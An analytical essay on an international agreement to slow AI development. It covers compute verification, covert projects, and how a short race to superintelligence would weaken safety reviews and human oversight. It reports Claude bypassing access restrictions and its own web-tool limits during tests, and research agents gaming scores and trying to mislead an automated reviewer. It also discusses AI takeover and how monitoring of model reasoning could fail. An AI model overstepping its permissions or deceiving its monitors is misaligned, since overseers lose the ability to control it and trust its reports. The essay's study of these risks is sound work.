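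How the benefits are shared therefore affects stability. In the example with a 30% risk and no chance of stopping a sprint, if a country came to see the deal as unfair and valued it at 70 points instead of 80, the threshold would fall from 26% to zero. If rapid growth and the citizens' dividend raised the deal's value to 90, the threshold would rise to 42%. Friedman doubts that a deal can satisfy both sides, because the concessions most likely to attract China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington would find hardest to accept.

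The temptation would also be weaker if coming second were less bad. *Plan A by AI 2040* raises the possibility that the race is not winner-take-all, and that the losers would merely be billionaires while the winners were trillionaires. If a rival's victory were worth 60 points instead of 20, the threshold in the same example would again be 42%.

### Why fear of losing control favours restraint

In the game, a high risk of losing control is the strongest reason to keep to an agreement. With a 60% risk, a country would need to be 71% sure of its rival's intentions before sprinting made sense, even if it had no way to stop the rival. Two sprints might be more dangerous than one, because both developers would be in a hurry. If the risk rose to 80% when both sides raced, the country would need to be 91% sure.

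In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo said that under current conditions AI would more likely than not turn on the people who built it. He contrasted this with nuclear weapons, which are very unlikely to harm the country that owns them. Unlike a government that broke an arms control agreement during the Cold War, one that rushed to superintelligence could not count on controlling what it gained.

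Kokotajlo pointed out that superintelligence could also help a president win power struggles at home, whereas a president could hardly become a dictator by threatening American cities with nuclear weapons. Many people in the winning country would therefore have reason to oppose the race, though the leaders who decide whether to sprint may not share that concern.

Restraint also depends on what leaders believe about the risk, and they may disagree with each other or with Kokotajlo. If one government thought its own engineers could keep the risk down to 10%, it would have a reason to sprint even against a rival it fully trusted, provided the rival was unlikely to stop it. The rival's caution would not remove that reason, and might make the sprint look safer.

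Progress in safety research could have the same effect. In the game, reducing the risk from 60% to 30% lowers the threshold from 71% to 26% when nobody can stop a sprint. A breakdown would then be less likely to end in catastrophe, but governments would also have less reason to prevent it. Plan A relies on better verification to keep the deal in place as fear of catastrophe fades.

Kokotajlo expects a working agreement to resemble the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War more than a treaty that governments sign and then leave to inspectors. Hundreds of officials on each side would be in constant contact, even though neither government fully trusted the other. This contact could clear up a false alarm before it started a race. But the wartime alliance depended on a common enemy and broke down within a few years of Germany's defeat.

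## How much of a short sprint outsiders could see

Other governments can respond to a sprint only if they find out about it early enough. They have to notice that something is wrong, confirm that it is a breach and not a fault in the equipment, and decide what to do. What remains of the sprint after that is the time they have to act:

Time left to act = length of sprint − (time to notice + time to confirm + time to decide)

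No AI agreement with such monitoring exists yet, so the delays in this table are illustrative.

| Monitoring | Notice | Confirm | Decide | Left of a one-year sprint | Left of a two-week sprint | Left of a one-day sprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors in every data centre, with a response agreed in advance | 1 hour | 5 hours | 6 hours | 364.5 days | 13.5 days | 12 hours |
| Daily checks by inspectors | 1 day | 2 days | 4 days | 358 days | 7 days | none |
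| Satellites and spies only | 30 days | 15 days | 15 days | 305 days | none | none |

If a sprint takes a year, even slow monitoring leaves outsiders ten months to act. If it takes two weeks, whether they have any time depends on having people or instruments inside the data centres. If it takes a day, only the fastest monitoring arrangement leaves any time, and better sensors would hardly help because 11 of its 12 hours of delay come from confirming the sprint and deciding how to respond. Forethought warns that taking several days to detect a breach could be too slow, and that deliberating for a few days afterwards could also be fatal.

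Confirming a breach takes time because monitoring systems make mistakes. Suppose sensors check each of 1,000 data centres once a day and wrongly report a breach in one of every 10,000 checks. They would produce about 37 false alarms a year, and no government could treat each one as the start of a race to superintelligence. With one error in every ten million checks, a false alarm would occur only about every 27 years, and leaders might be willing to act within hours.

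### What verification would watch

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into finding existing chips, tracking new ones into monitored buildings, and checking what the monitored chips do. In the eight proposals for AI agreements it compares, most attention goes to the monitored chips.

Using public sources, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them. It could name the buildings for only 15%, though it looked only for large sites. Governments could also use sales records, compulsory declarations and intelligence. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggests that inspectors could film the production lines and count components at each stage.

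By taking inventory, inspectors would discover missing chips within weeks or months, depending on how often they counted. That is soon enough to catch someone collecting chips for a covert project. But an inventory would not reveal a sprint in declared data centres, because every chip would still be in its place.

Satellites have a similar limitation, because a data centre already running at full power looks much the same from above whatever its chips are computing. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. Satellite images can also be used to check what companies say. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* studied one site in Memphis and one in the United Arab Emirates, and found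 that the images did not match the companies' announcements. Since a data centre takes a year or more to build, monthly images are frequent enough to catch a new one.

Monitors need access to the data centres themselves to notice a sprint of two weeks or less. Sensors on power lines and network cables could detect a change within minutes, such as thousands of chips switching from serving separate customers to exchanging data for one large training run. Inspectors on site could then ask the operators to explain the change.

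Researchers have also designed ways to check what chips compute without exposing trade secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a device on every cable that carries data into or out of a data centre. The device computes a hash, a short code that would no longer match the data if anyone later altered it. Auditors receive only the hashes, but they can demand the data behind any of them and have a secure facility check it. A related design, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, would also link each model run to the hardware it used and the time it took place.

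Auditors would not need to check everything. In the scheme that *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes, they would pick records at random. If a share f of the records contains forbidden work and auditors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one violation is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the records contain forbidden work, checking a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of finding some. An all-out sprint would be far easier to catch. If it took up half of a data centre's work, a sample of ten would give a 99.9% chance. The delay would then depend mainly on how often auditors drew a sample. If they drew one a day, the first would come on average about 12 hours into a sprint, which is halfway through a one-day sprint.

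*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares verification to a tax audit, which uncovers violations after they have happened. Late audits work for taxes because the state can still collect the money. The damage from a one-day sprint may be irreversible, which is one reason to combine audits with hardware limits that block forbidden work in advance. The paper also proposes such limits.

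Monitors also have to recognise forbidden work when they find it, which is easier under some agreements than others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban every training run above 10^24 operations. One million H100s, at a typical 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, would pass that limit in about 40 minutes, so a large sprint would break the rule almost at once. Plan A has no such simple test, because it allows very large training runs and expects billions of AI researchers to study safety in the declared data centres. Monitors would have to tell whether those researchers had switched to making AI more capable, even though some experiments serve both purposes.

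Outsiders could also learn about a sprint from the people involved. A MIRI researcher guesses that progress in the best algorithms would fall to about a third of its present pace if the top 500 researchers stopped working on them. Auditors could track a group that small, and could work inside AI companies, as two resident government inspectors do at every American nuclear power plant. The same researcher expects verification to become harder once AI can do the research, because a sprint would then need very few people and there would be fewer potential whistleblowers.

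The instruments for monitoring data centres aren't finished. Astral Codex Ten reports that they would take one to two years to get ready, so an agreement reached in a hurry would have to start with inspectors, cameras and switched-off chips.

### If the inspectors have to leave

If a government openly ended the agreement and expelled the inspectors, its rivals would know immediately that a sprint might have begun. They would lose the sensors, the cameras and the records of what the chips compute, but they would still know from the last inventory roughly how many chips the government had and where they were. Satellites and spies could provide a little more information.

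North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002. Foreign governments could still watch its reactor from space, but they could no longer measure how much plutonium the country was separating for weapons. North Korea conducted its first nuclear test in October 2006, almost four years later, after several rounds of talks with five other countries.

A short sprint would leave rivals just as uncertain, but with far less time. If the defector had a hundred times the compute it would have had without the deal, AI research that would have taken a year might take 4 to 58 days, depending on how well it can run in parallel. On the fifth day, a rival could not tell whether the sprint was finished or less than a tenth complete. It might attack a country still weeks from superintelligence, or negotiate with one that already had it. A treaty could require inspectors to stay during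 a notice period, but a government about to sprint would have little reason to obey.

In a secret sprint, the agreement would still be in force and the inspectors would still be at work, but they would have no warning of a breach. If the sprint used declared data centres, the sensors and sampled records would be the best hope of noticing it. Davidson, who says he is not an expert on verification, thinks it will be very difficult to make such monitoring reliable against a government trying to deceive the inspectors. If the sprint relied on undeclared chips, it would probably have far fewer chips and take much longer.

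### How large a covert project could be

Published estimates of a covert project's size seem to disagree, mostly because they are percentages of different totals. In one branch of Plan A, China runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The AI Futures Project compares this with a world stock of about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of which is used for AI research and development (R&D). The covert project therefore has 0.25% of all compute, or 0.5% of the compute used for AI R&D.

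The AI Futures Project's median estimate for a covert project is about 0.5% of the world's compute, which would be one million H100-equivalents in 2029. Governments could trace an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 1.5%, or three million H100-equivalents, untraced. But those chips could belong to many owners, and a covert project would have only some of them. Astral Codex Ten also applies the 1.5% to each country's own chips. China had about 8% of the world's compute before the deal, so it could hide about 240,000 H100-equivalents.

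| Estimate | H100-equivalents, if the world has 200 million |
|---|---|
| 1.5% of the world's compute | 3 million |
| 0.5% of the world's compute | 1 million |
| China's covert project in the scenario | 500,000 |
| 1.5% of China's compute | 240,000 |

The scenario is thus about twice as pessimistic about China as the 1.5% figure would suggest, with some reason. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate was 3 to 4% of the world's stock and about a third of China's. However, American officials missed these chips when they had no access to Chinese data centres. Joint inspections would probably find many of them, and others would have worn out by the 2030s.

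A MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would stay unmonitored under a different agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence altogether. The upper figure is about 3% of the world's stock in January 2026, which is again more than 1.5%.

### Why it would need about a decade

In the covert branch of Plan A, the Chinese project would not reach superintelligence until about 2044. One reader asked why it would need more than ten years to do what would have taken about a year without the deal. The AI Futures Project replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that a covert project would have far less of it than an ordinary one.

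The speed factor gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose a leading company would have had a fifth of the compute used for AI research, or 20 million H100-equivalents. The covert project has one fortieth of that. If ten times the compute makes progress five times as fast, a year of the company's work would take the covert project about 13 years. With Davidson and Houlden's slightly lower estimate of the benefit of extra compute, it would take nine. This reconstruction relies on a guess about the company's share of compute and isn't the AI Futures Project's own calculation, but it gives about the same answer.

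The estimate depends heavily on preventing the covert project from getting good algorithms. If published research made the project's chips ten times as productive, the 13 years would shrink to less than three. For a similar reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as dangerous AI comes to need less compute, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of verification to fail.

An intelligence service that would probably discover a ten-year covert project would almost certainly miss a two-week sprint, because the longer project gives it many more chances. The power figures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) imply that 500,000 H100s would draw about 650 megawatts. Chips four years newer would need about 100 megawatts for the same work, still ten times the smallest load satellites can reliably find at a single site. People involved might also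 talk. One commenter on Plan A puts the chance that spies would uncover a covert project at more than 70%, though that estimate assumes a world that has dismantled its chip industry. If the chance is 70% over ten years and the same every year, it is about 11% a year and less than 0.5% over two weeks.

A small hidden share of compute also becomes more dangerous as the total grows. According to another commenter, Plan A aims for 99.99% confidence that 99.9% of compute has passed verification. If the world's stock grew ten-thousandfold between 2030 and 2040, the remaining 0.1% would be ten times the 2030 total. Whoever controlled it could sprint to superintelligence in weeks or months rather than a decade. But the unverified share should fall over time, since nearly all new chips would come from monitored factories. The AI Futures Project expects lie detectors and better monitoring to make governments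 very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists.

### What people would see at home

Citizens and legislators in the country that sprinted might know even less than foreign governments. AI companies use their most capable models internally before they release them, and outsiders usually learn what a model can do only when it comes out. A company in a two-week sprint might release nothing until the sprint was over. Even after a release, outsiders may miss important changes. OpenAI's pretraining began to improve much faster in February 2026, but the company didn't publish the figures until November.

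Current disclosure rules suit a slower pace of progress. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Fast progress alone does not count as an incident, and even if it did, the 15-day deadline would fall at about the end of the sprint in the 2033 example.

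Independent evaluators can see more, but they have found it hard to share what they learn. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by a METR researcher for Planned Obsolescence, describes how METR prepared a report on the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to show that each question was obviously linked to that risk, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the evidence. In METR's first test from inside a company, a single employee took part, and for three weeks he could not tell his own manager how it was going. That is longer than the sprint in the 2033 example.

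Access has improved since then. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

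An evaluator inside a company might notice a sprint on its first day. A two-week delay in publishing the news would matter little today, but in a short sprint it could take up all the available time. Anthropic compares its METR evaluators to examiners who work inside banks. Bank examiners report to a government agency that can order a bank to change course, but METR is a nonprofit with no such power. If the government had ordered the sprint, reporting to an agency would not inform the legislature or the public.

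Plan A's rule that companies must publish their research would help more than a handful of evaluators could. Planned Obsolescence expects that researchers at competing companies could point out breaches as they happened, since they have the expertise and a motive to look for them. That would work while the agreement held, but a government that left it could close the research logs the day its sprint began.

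## Why a short sprint raises the risk of losing control of AI

Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems that act against their intentions. Developers try to prevent it by testing each new model and fixing its faults before using it to build the next one. The people running a sprint would see far more of it than outsiders would, but they might not have time to act on what they saw.

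### Fewer rounds of testing and correction

Suppose a careful review of a new model takes two weeks, including repairs. A developer can fit about 26 reviews into a year-long stretch of development. If a hundred times the compute shortens that stretch to 15 days, the developer has time for one review, and if ten thousand times the compute shortens it to 14 hours, the developer can't complete a review.

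As a rough illustration with invented numbers, suppose AI goes through 26 generations on the way to superintelligence. Each has a 1% chance of failing in a way that nobody can fix later, and a review catches nine out of ten such failures in time. If the process takes a year, the developer can review every generation, and the chance that at least one failure gets through is about 3%. If it takes two weeks, there is time for only one review, and the chance is 22%. If it takes 14 hours, there is time for none, and the chance is 23%. On these assumptions, most of the added danger comes from shortening the process from a year to two weeks.

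Each review in a short sprint would also have to cover a much bigger change. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that going from full automation of AI research to superintelligence takes a ten-order-of-magnitude increase in effective compute. If 26 reviews were spread evenly over that increase, effective compute would grow about 2.4-fold between reviews, which is less than five months of progress at recent rates. With a single review halfway, it would grow 100,000-fold before the review and again after it, or about five years of progress each time.

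Steps of fixed length could leave more time for testing. A 15-day sprint would have room for three reviews if stretched to 50 days, and eight if stretched to 120 days.

Carlsmith favors applying safety standards again at each new level of capability and deciding each time whether to continue. He warns against picturing a slowdown as a single pause in which researchers solve the safety problem for good. In a sprint, even a previously careful developer would skip most of the decisions about whether to continue.

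### Less time to notice warning signs

Milder failures that people can learn from may come before a dangerous one. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several from tests and internal use. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

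Anthropic found that these actions had minimal real-world impact, and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported on 30 July and 9 September. It cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). The company had time to find a problem, work out what had happened and change its practice. Its three reports span ten weeks, almost five times the length of a 15-day sprint, although it may have fixed some of the problems long before it published them. A developer in a sprint would have little time for such an investigation, and would be reluctant to take away a tool that its AI researchers were using.

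Finding these incidents also takes a lot of searching. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet during tests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A person reading one transcript a minute for eight hours a day would need about a million working days to finish. Software can search much faster, but people still have to decide what it should look for and what the results mean.

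### Human review falls behind

People already struggle to keep up with what AI produces, and extra compute would multiply the output without adding human reviewers. *Automated alignment researchers*, from Anthropic, raises the possibility that models will write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand, which could make it very difficult to tell whether the models are acting as intended. Even if a careful reviewer could check 200 lines an hour, one million lines would take 5,000 hours. Finishing within a 15-day sprint would require 42 reviewers working eight hours every day, and automated researchers could write far more than a million lines in that time.

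Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts, is quicker than reading everything it produces. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, called such monitoring a valuable but fragile opportunity for AI safety that developers' choices could destroy. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) drew on tests at the UK's AI Security Institute and reported that many of the properties that make AI possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

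OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what their written reasoning shows. Models with better pretraining or certain design changes reasoned better without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on AI-generated data could give models more control over what they wrote. Both measures are imperfect, but OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

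Plan A relies on plentiful compute to keep AI reasoning readable, but a defector could use the extra chips for a much larger pretraining run. The resulting model might be able to do much of its reasoning without writing it down, even if the defector used no banned technique.

### Research handed to AI systems

In a sprint, AI would have to do most of the safety research because people would be too slow. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI can do this work today. They chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, such as deception, invented facts, and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents devised training methods, tried each on a small open model for about 30 minutes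 on a single chip, and used the scores to improve their next attempt. Chen and colleagues kept one test hidden from the agents to check that the improvements were real.

The best methods reduced all ten failures on the hidden tests and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour, and the human researchers $150. The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

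In another experiment, closer to what a sprint would require, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% in an automated safety audit. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full safety training, scored 72%.

These results are impressive, but they are for problems that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures have no benchmark for agents to work on. Other failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. Safety could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

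Chen and colleagues also confirmed cheating by the agents in 39 of the 1,601 runs they examined, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, it tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of the cheating affected the reported results. But the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The monitor and the agents both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so a fault in that model could have affected both.

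AI does worse when success is hard to measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models agreed with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for an experienced human. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) asked six leading models to propose 415 small experiments and rank them before anyone ran them. Three AI auditors later judged the results. The models' top choices matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks would have, but Kanke could not show that they were better than taking the first experiment on each list.

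Plentiful compute would make up for some of this weakness, since a developer could try the poor ideas along with the good ones. But someone would still have to judge whether a new model was safe enough to build on, and nobody has a reliable test for that.

### Giving up safety for speed

A developer in a race can save time by skipping reviews, and the shorter the sprint, the more it gains by doing so. The table shows how much a developer loses if it stops work for a single two-week review.

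| Length without a review | Length with one review | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 379 days | 4% |
| 15 days | 29 days | almost twofold |
| 14 hours | 14 days and 14 hours | 25-fold |

A developer with a one-month lead in a year-long race could stop for two reviews and still finish first, but if developers start a 15-day race on the same day, any that stopped for one review would probably lose.

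The same pressure discourages developers from accepting a safety tax, the extra compute or time that a safer method needs, because the collapsed agreement no longer keeps rivals from using less safe methods. Suppose the safer method needs ten times the compute, and a tenfold difference in compute changes the speed of progress fivefold. A developer who could finish in 15 days with the less safe method would then need 75 days with the safer one.

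In a short sprint, developers would be tempted to bring back banned techniques. The most worrying may be neuralese, which is model reasoning that people can't read. If a defector switched to it, monitors that rely on reading the model's reasoning would stop working. The safety research done during the slowdown might also lose much of its value. One Plan A author points out that lessons about one type of AI may not apply to the next, and gives the example of a long slowdown before the invention of the transformer. Researchers would have spent years studying how to make the older systems safe, then had to discard most of that work.

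A defector's leaders could be as afraid of losing control as anyone else, and they might still keep to the safer methods if they were confident of their lead. But leaving the agreement would give their rivals a reason to hurry, and the leaders might soon have to worry about those rivals too.

### The case that compute also makes a sprint safer

The chips that speed up capabilities research can also speed up safety research. If both became 25 times as fast, a two-week review would take about 13 hours, and a developer could still fit 26 of them into a 15-day sprint. If safety research kept pace in a 14-hour sprint, each review would take about half an hour. A sprint would then include as much safety work per step as a year of ordinary progress.

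Some safety work benefits greatly from more chips. If a model misbehaves in one of every 100,000 tasks, a developer has to run about 300,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. With a hundred times the compute, the developer could run a hundred times as many tasks at once. Experiments like those of Chen and colleagues, in which each attempt takes half an hour on one chip, are also easy to run in large numbers.

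Much of the safety research could be finished before the sprint began. Rodriguez and Cox describe Plan A as a cautious decade spent solving alignment. If the AIs doing its safety research thought 100 times as fast as people, each could do 500 years of thinking between 2035 and 2040, but only about four years in a 15-day sprint and about two months in a 14-hour sprint. One Plan A author believes that a sufficient science of alignment might take hundreds or thousands of years to develop at human speed. A long halt could provide time for that much work, and a defector could then use the published results. Without a slowdown, developers would have made the final advance to superintelligence in 2030 with much poorer methods.

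In a comment quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Nate Soares of MIRI says that people who spend these years working with AIs on alignment "are likely to converge on wrong answers". He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, but he thinks people would probably push ahead anyway. Even so, he thinks attempting Plan A might produce enough evidence to persuade world leaders to stop altogether.

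### Whether AI reviewers deserve trust

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith treats automating alignment research as an especially important use of AI labour and tries to clarify the different ways it can fail. The risk in a sprint depends heavily on how much of each review people can safely leave to AI. The next table again starts from a review that takes two weeks at today's speed, and assumes that extra compute speeds up AI reviewers as much as it does the rest of the work.

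| Who does the review | Reviews in one year | Reviews in 15 days | Reviews in 14 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 26 | 1 | 0 |
| AI, with one day for people to decide | 26 | 9 | 0 |
| AI alone | 26 | 26 | 26 |

In the example with 26 generations, nine reviews in which a human makes the decision, each with a 90% chance of catching a failure, reduce the risk from 23% to 16%. If AI alone reviewed every generation, the risk would fall to about 3% with the same 90% catch rate, or to 12% with a 50% catch rate. AI reviewers would do better than the nine human reviews if they caught more than about a third of the failures. A developer in a sprint would therefore have a reason to leave people out of the reviews even if the AI reviewers were mediocre.

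The reviewers may share the faults they are supposed to find. If they caught nothing, the risk would remain at 23% even though the developer had 26 favourable reports. Running more copies of the reviewer would not help much either, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If 101 judges made their mistakes independently and were each right 60% of the time, like the best model in the study by Baig and colleagues, a majority of them would be right about 98% of the time. A majority of 101 copies may be little more accurate than a single copy.

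Developers could test AI reviewers during a slowdown by hiding known faults in models and counting how many the reviewers find. This would measure how well the reviewers find the kinds of faults people have thought of, in models developers can already build. But in a sprint, new models would soon be far more capable than the ones used in those tests. The developer would have to rely on the old reviewers to judge systems much more capable than themselves, or let untested new models do the reviewing.

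The case for optimism is stronger if the agreement collapses later, at least as far as the quality of the methods is concerned. By 2033, researchers would have had three years to work with AI below the level of top experts. By 2040, they would have had far more time and better AI. But a sprint in 2040 could be over in 14 hours, and if the developers had trusted the wrong system, they would probably not find out in time.

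### How the added harm depends on the starting risk

In Forethought's critique of Plan A, Davidson argues that the higher the risk already is, the less a faster sprint can add to it. If an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it a hundred times as fast can't make things much worse. But if, without an agreement, a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion and kept the risk of extinction to only 10%, a broken agreement could raise that risk substantially.

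The overall risk also depends on how likely the deal is to collapse. The table below applies Davidson's two starting risks to a deal with a 25% chance of outright collapse within ten years. The risks after a deal holds or collapses are invented for illustration.

| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without a deal | 99% | 10% |
| Risk if the deal holds | 50% | 2% |
| Risk if the deal collapses into a sprint | 99.9% | 50% |
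| Overall risk with the deal | 62% | 14% |
| Chance of collapse at which the deal stops helping | 98% | 17% |

The pessimist should want the deal even if it will almost certainly collapse, while the optimist should want it only if the chance of collapse is below about 17% or the chips are out of reach when it fails. People who agree on how dangerous a sprint would be can therefore disagree about Plan A because they expect different outcomes without it. Davidson still thinks Plan A would reduce the overall risk of an AI takeover.

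One of Plan A's authors has published personal estimates of the chance of a great future under three regimes:

- 95% with a well-executed version of Plan A that lasts ten years and follows the path in the scenario.
- 50% with a ten-year slowdown that relies on harsh limits on compute and makes no exception for safety research, because regulators can't tell it apart from research on capabilities.
- 20% with no slowdown.

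These are one person's judgements, and a future could fail to be great for reasons other than loss of control. They do show that the author thinks much depends on how a slowdown is run, since the gap between a good slowdown and a crude one is larger than the gap between a crude one and none. The author also warns that unused compute could easily make a failed slowdown more dangerous than no slowdown.

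Plan A's 95% chance of a great future applies only if the plan works as intended, and the AI Futures Project estimates that an agreement has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously weakening within ten years. Even if every such failure ended badly, Plan A would offer a 47.5% chance of a great future on these figures, more than twice the 20% chance without a slowdown. Someone who put the chance without a slowdown at 80% would have to believe that at least 65% of failed agreements would end well to consider Plan A at least as good.

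## Why a short sprint could give one actor decisive power

Even if superintelligent AI did exactly what its developers wanted, the developers or the leaders behind them might use it to overpower everyone else. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a lead large enough for this a decisive strategic advantage. He argued that a fast transition to superintelligence makes such a lead more likely, because the first project can finish before its rivals catch up.

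The rivals may be other countries, if one state reaches superintelligence first and can dictate terms to the rest. They may also be the courts, legislature, army and voters of the leader's own country. A short sprint affects the two cases differently because a legislature, unlike a rival country, can't sprint too.

Bostrom defines a fast transition as one that takes minutes, hours or days. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) considered this very unlikely because compute would be limited and training a new model takes about three months. Davidson's later figure of one day for a sprint in 2040 assumes ten thousand times as much compute, which answers the objection about limited compute but not the one about training time.

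### What a week's head start is worth

Suppose two countries have equally good AI and equal compute, and one starts its sprint a week before the other. The first country will also finish a week earlier, however long the sprint takes. If the sprint is shorter, its monopoly on superintelligence still lasts a week, but the gap between the two countries' AI during that week is much wider.

The table uses Davidson and Houlden's rough estimate that superintelligence is ten orders of magnitude of effective compute beyond the full automation of AI research, and assumes steady progress over that distance. The last column gives the gap in years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year.

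| Length of the sprint | Share of it that one week covers | Leader's advantage in effective compute when it finishes | Equivalent at recent rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 1.6-fold | 10 weeks |
| 15 days | 47% | 46,000-fold | almost 5 years |
| 14 hours | all of it | 10 billion-fold | 10 years |

In a year-long race, the rival's AI is almost as good as the leader's when the leader finishes. In a 15-day race, the rival is about halfway to superintelligence at that point. In a 14-hour race, the leader has superintelligence for more than six days before the rival starts.

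A week is the total delay in the earlier example in which inspectors made daily checks.

### How a faster race shrinks a lead in compute

Countries with different amounts of compute would not progress at the same speed. In 2040, Plan A's scenario gives the United States 35% of the world's compute and China 20%. If ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, the exponent is about 0.7, and the ratio of their sprint times is:

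(35/20)^0.7 ≈ 1.48

If both countries start at the same time with equally good software, China takes 48% longer. The last column repeats the calculation for the shares before the deal, when the United States has 80% of the world's compute and China has 8%. With a tenth as much compute as the United States, China would take five times as long.

| Length of the American sprint | China finishes later by, with a 35:20 split | China finishes later by, with an 80:8 split |
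|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 175 days | 4 years |
| 15 days | 7 days | 60 days |
| 14 hours | 7 hours | 56 hours |

More compute shortens both sprints and the time between their finishes. With a 35:20 split, the leader's AI is always about three orders of magnitude of effective compute ahead when the leader finishes, but this advantage lasts half a year in the slowest race and seven hours in the fastest.

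By the same numbers, China could win a year-long race only if it sprinted for almost six months before the United States responded, and hiding a sprint for that long would be hard. In a 14-hour race, it could win by starting the evening before the United States did. The United States' larger share of the world's chips would therefore protect it much less against a surprise sprint in 2040.

How many chips each government commits could matter as much as how many it has. If the United States switched only half its chips to AI research and China switched all of its own, China would use 20% of the world's compute and the United States 17.5%. China would then finish first even if both started at the same time.

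### Turning superintelligence into power

A lead is decisive only if its holder can use it before the closest rival catches up. The quickest way to use it may be to stop the rival's sprint. An AI far better than people at hacking could try to delete the rival's models or shut down its data centres, perhaps within hours or days. The rival could defend itself by disconnecting its data centres from outside networks and keeping copies of its models offline. After a long slowdown, its expert-level AIs might also have spent years fixing security flaws in software. If the lead were only seven hours, the rival could catch up before even an effective cyberattack was finished.

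Military force would usually take longer. Better planning and better software for existing drones might help within days or weeks, but new weapons would still take time to build and test. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines could also threaten to retaliate even if it lost every data centre. To overcome that threat, the leader would need to find the submarines or stop the missiles, and trust a method that nobody had used in a war.

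The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 until August 1949, but it did not use those four years to dominate the Soviet Union. It had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and its leaders didn't want another world war. Superintelligence might be more versatile than a small stock of bombs, but to dominate a rival, its owners would also need enough usable weapons and the will to use them.

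The leader could instead try to outgrow its rivals. Robots directed by superintelligence could build factories that produce more robots, and the leader's output would then grow exponentially. How much the leader gained would depend on how quickly this industry doubled. The table shows how much larger the industry would become before a rival reached superintelligence and could expand at the same pace.

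| Length of the lead | Industry doubles every year | Every month | Every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 days | 39% larger | 57 times as large | beyond any physical limit |
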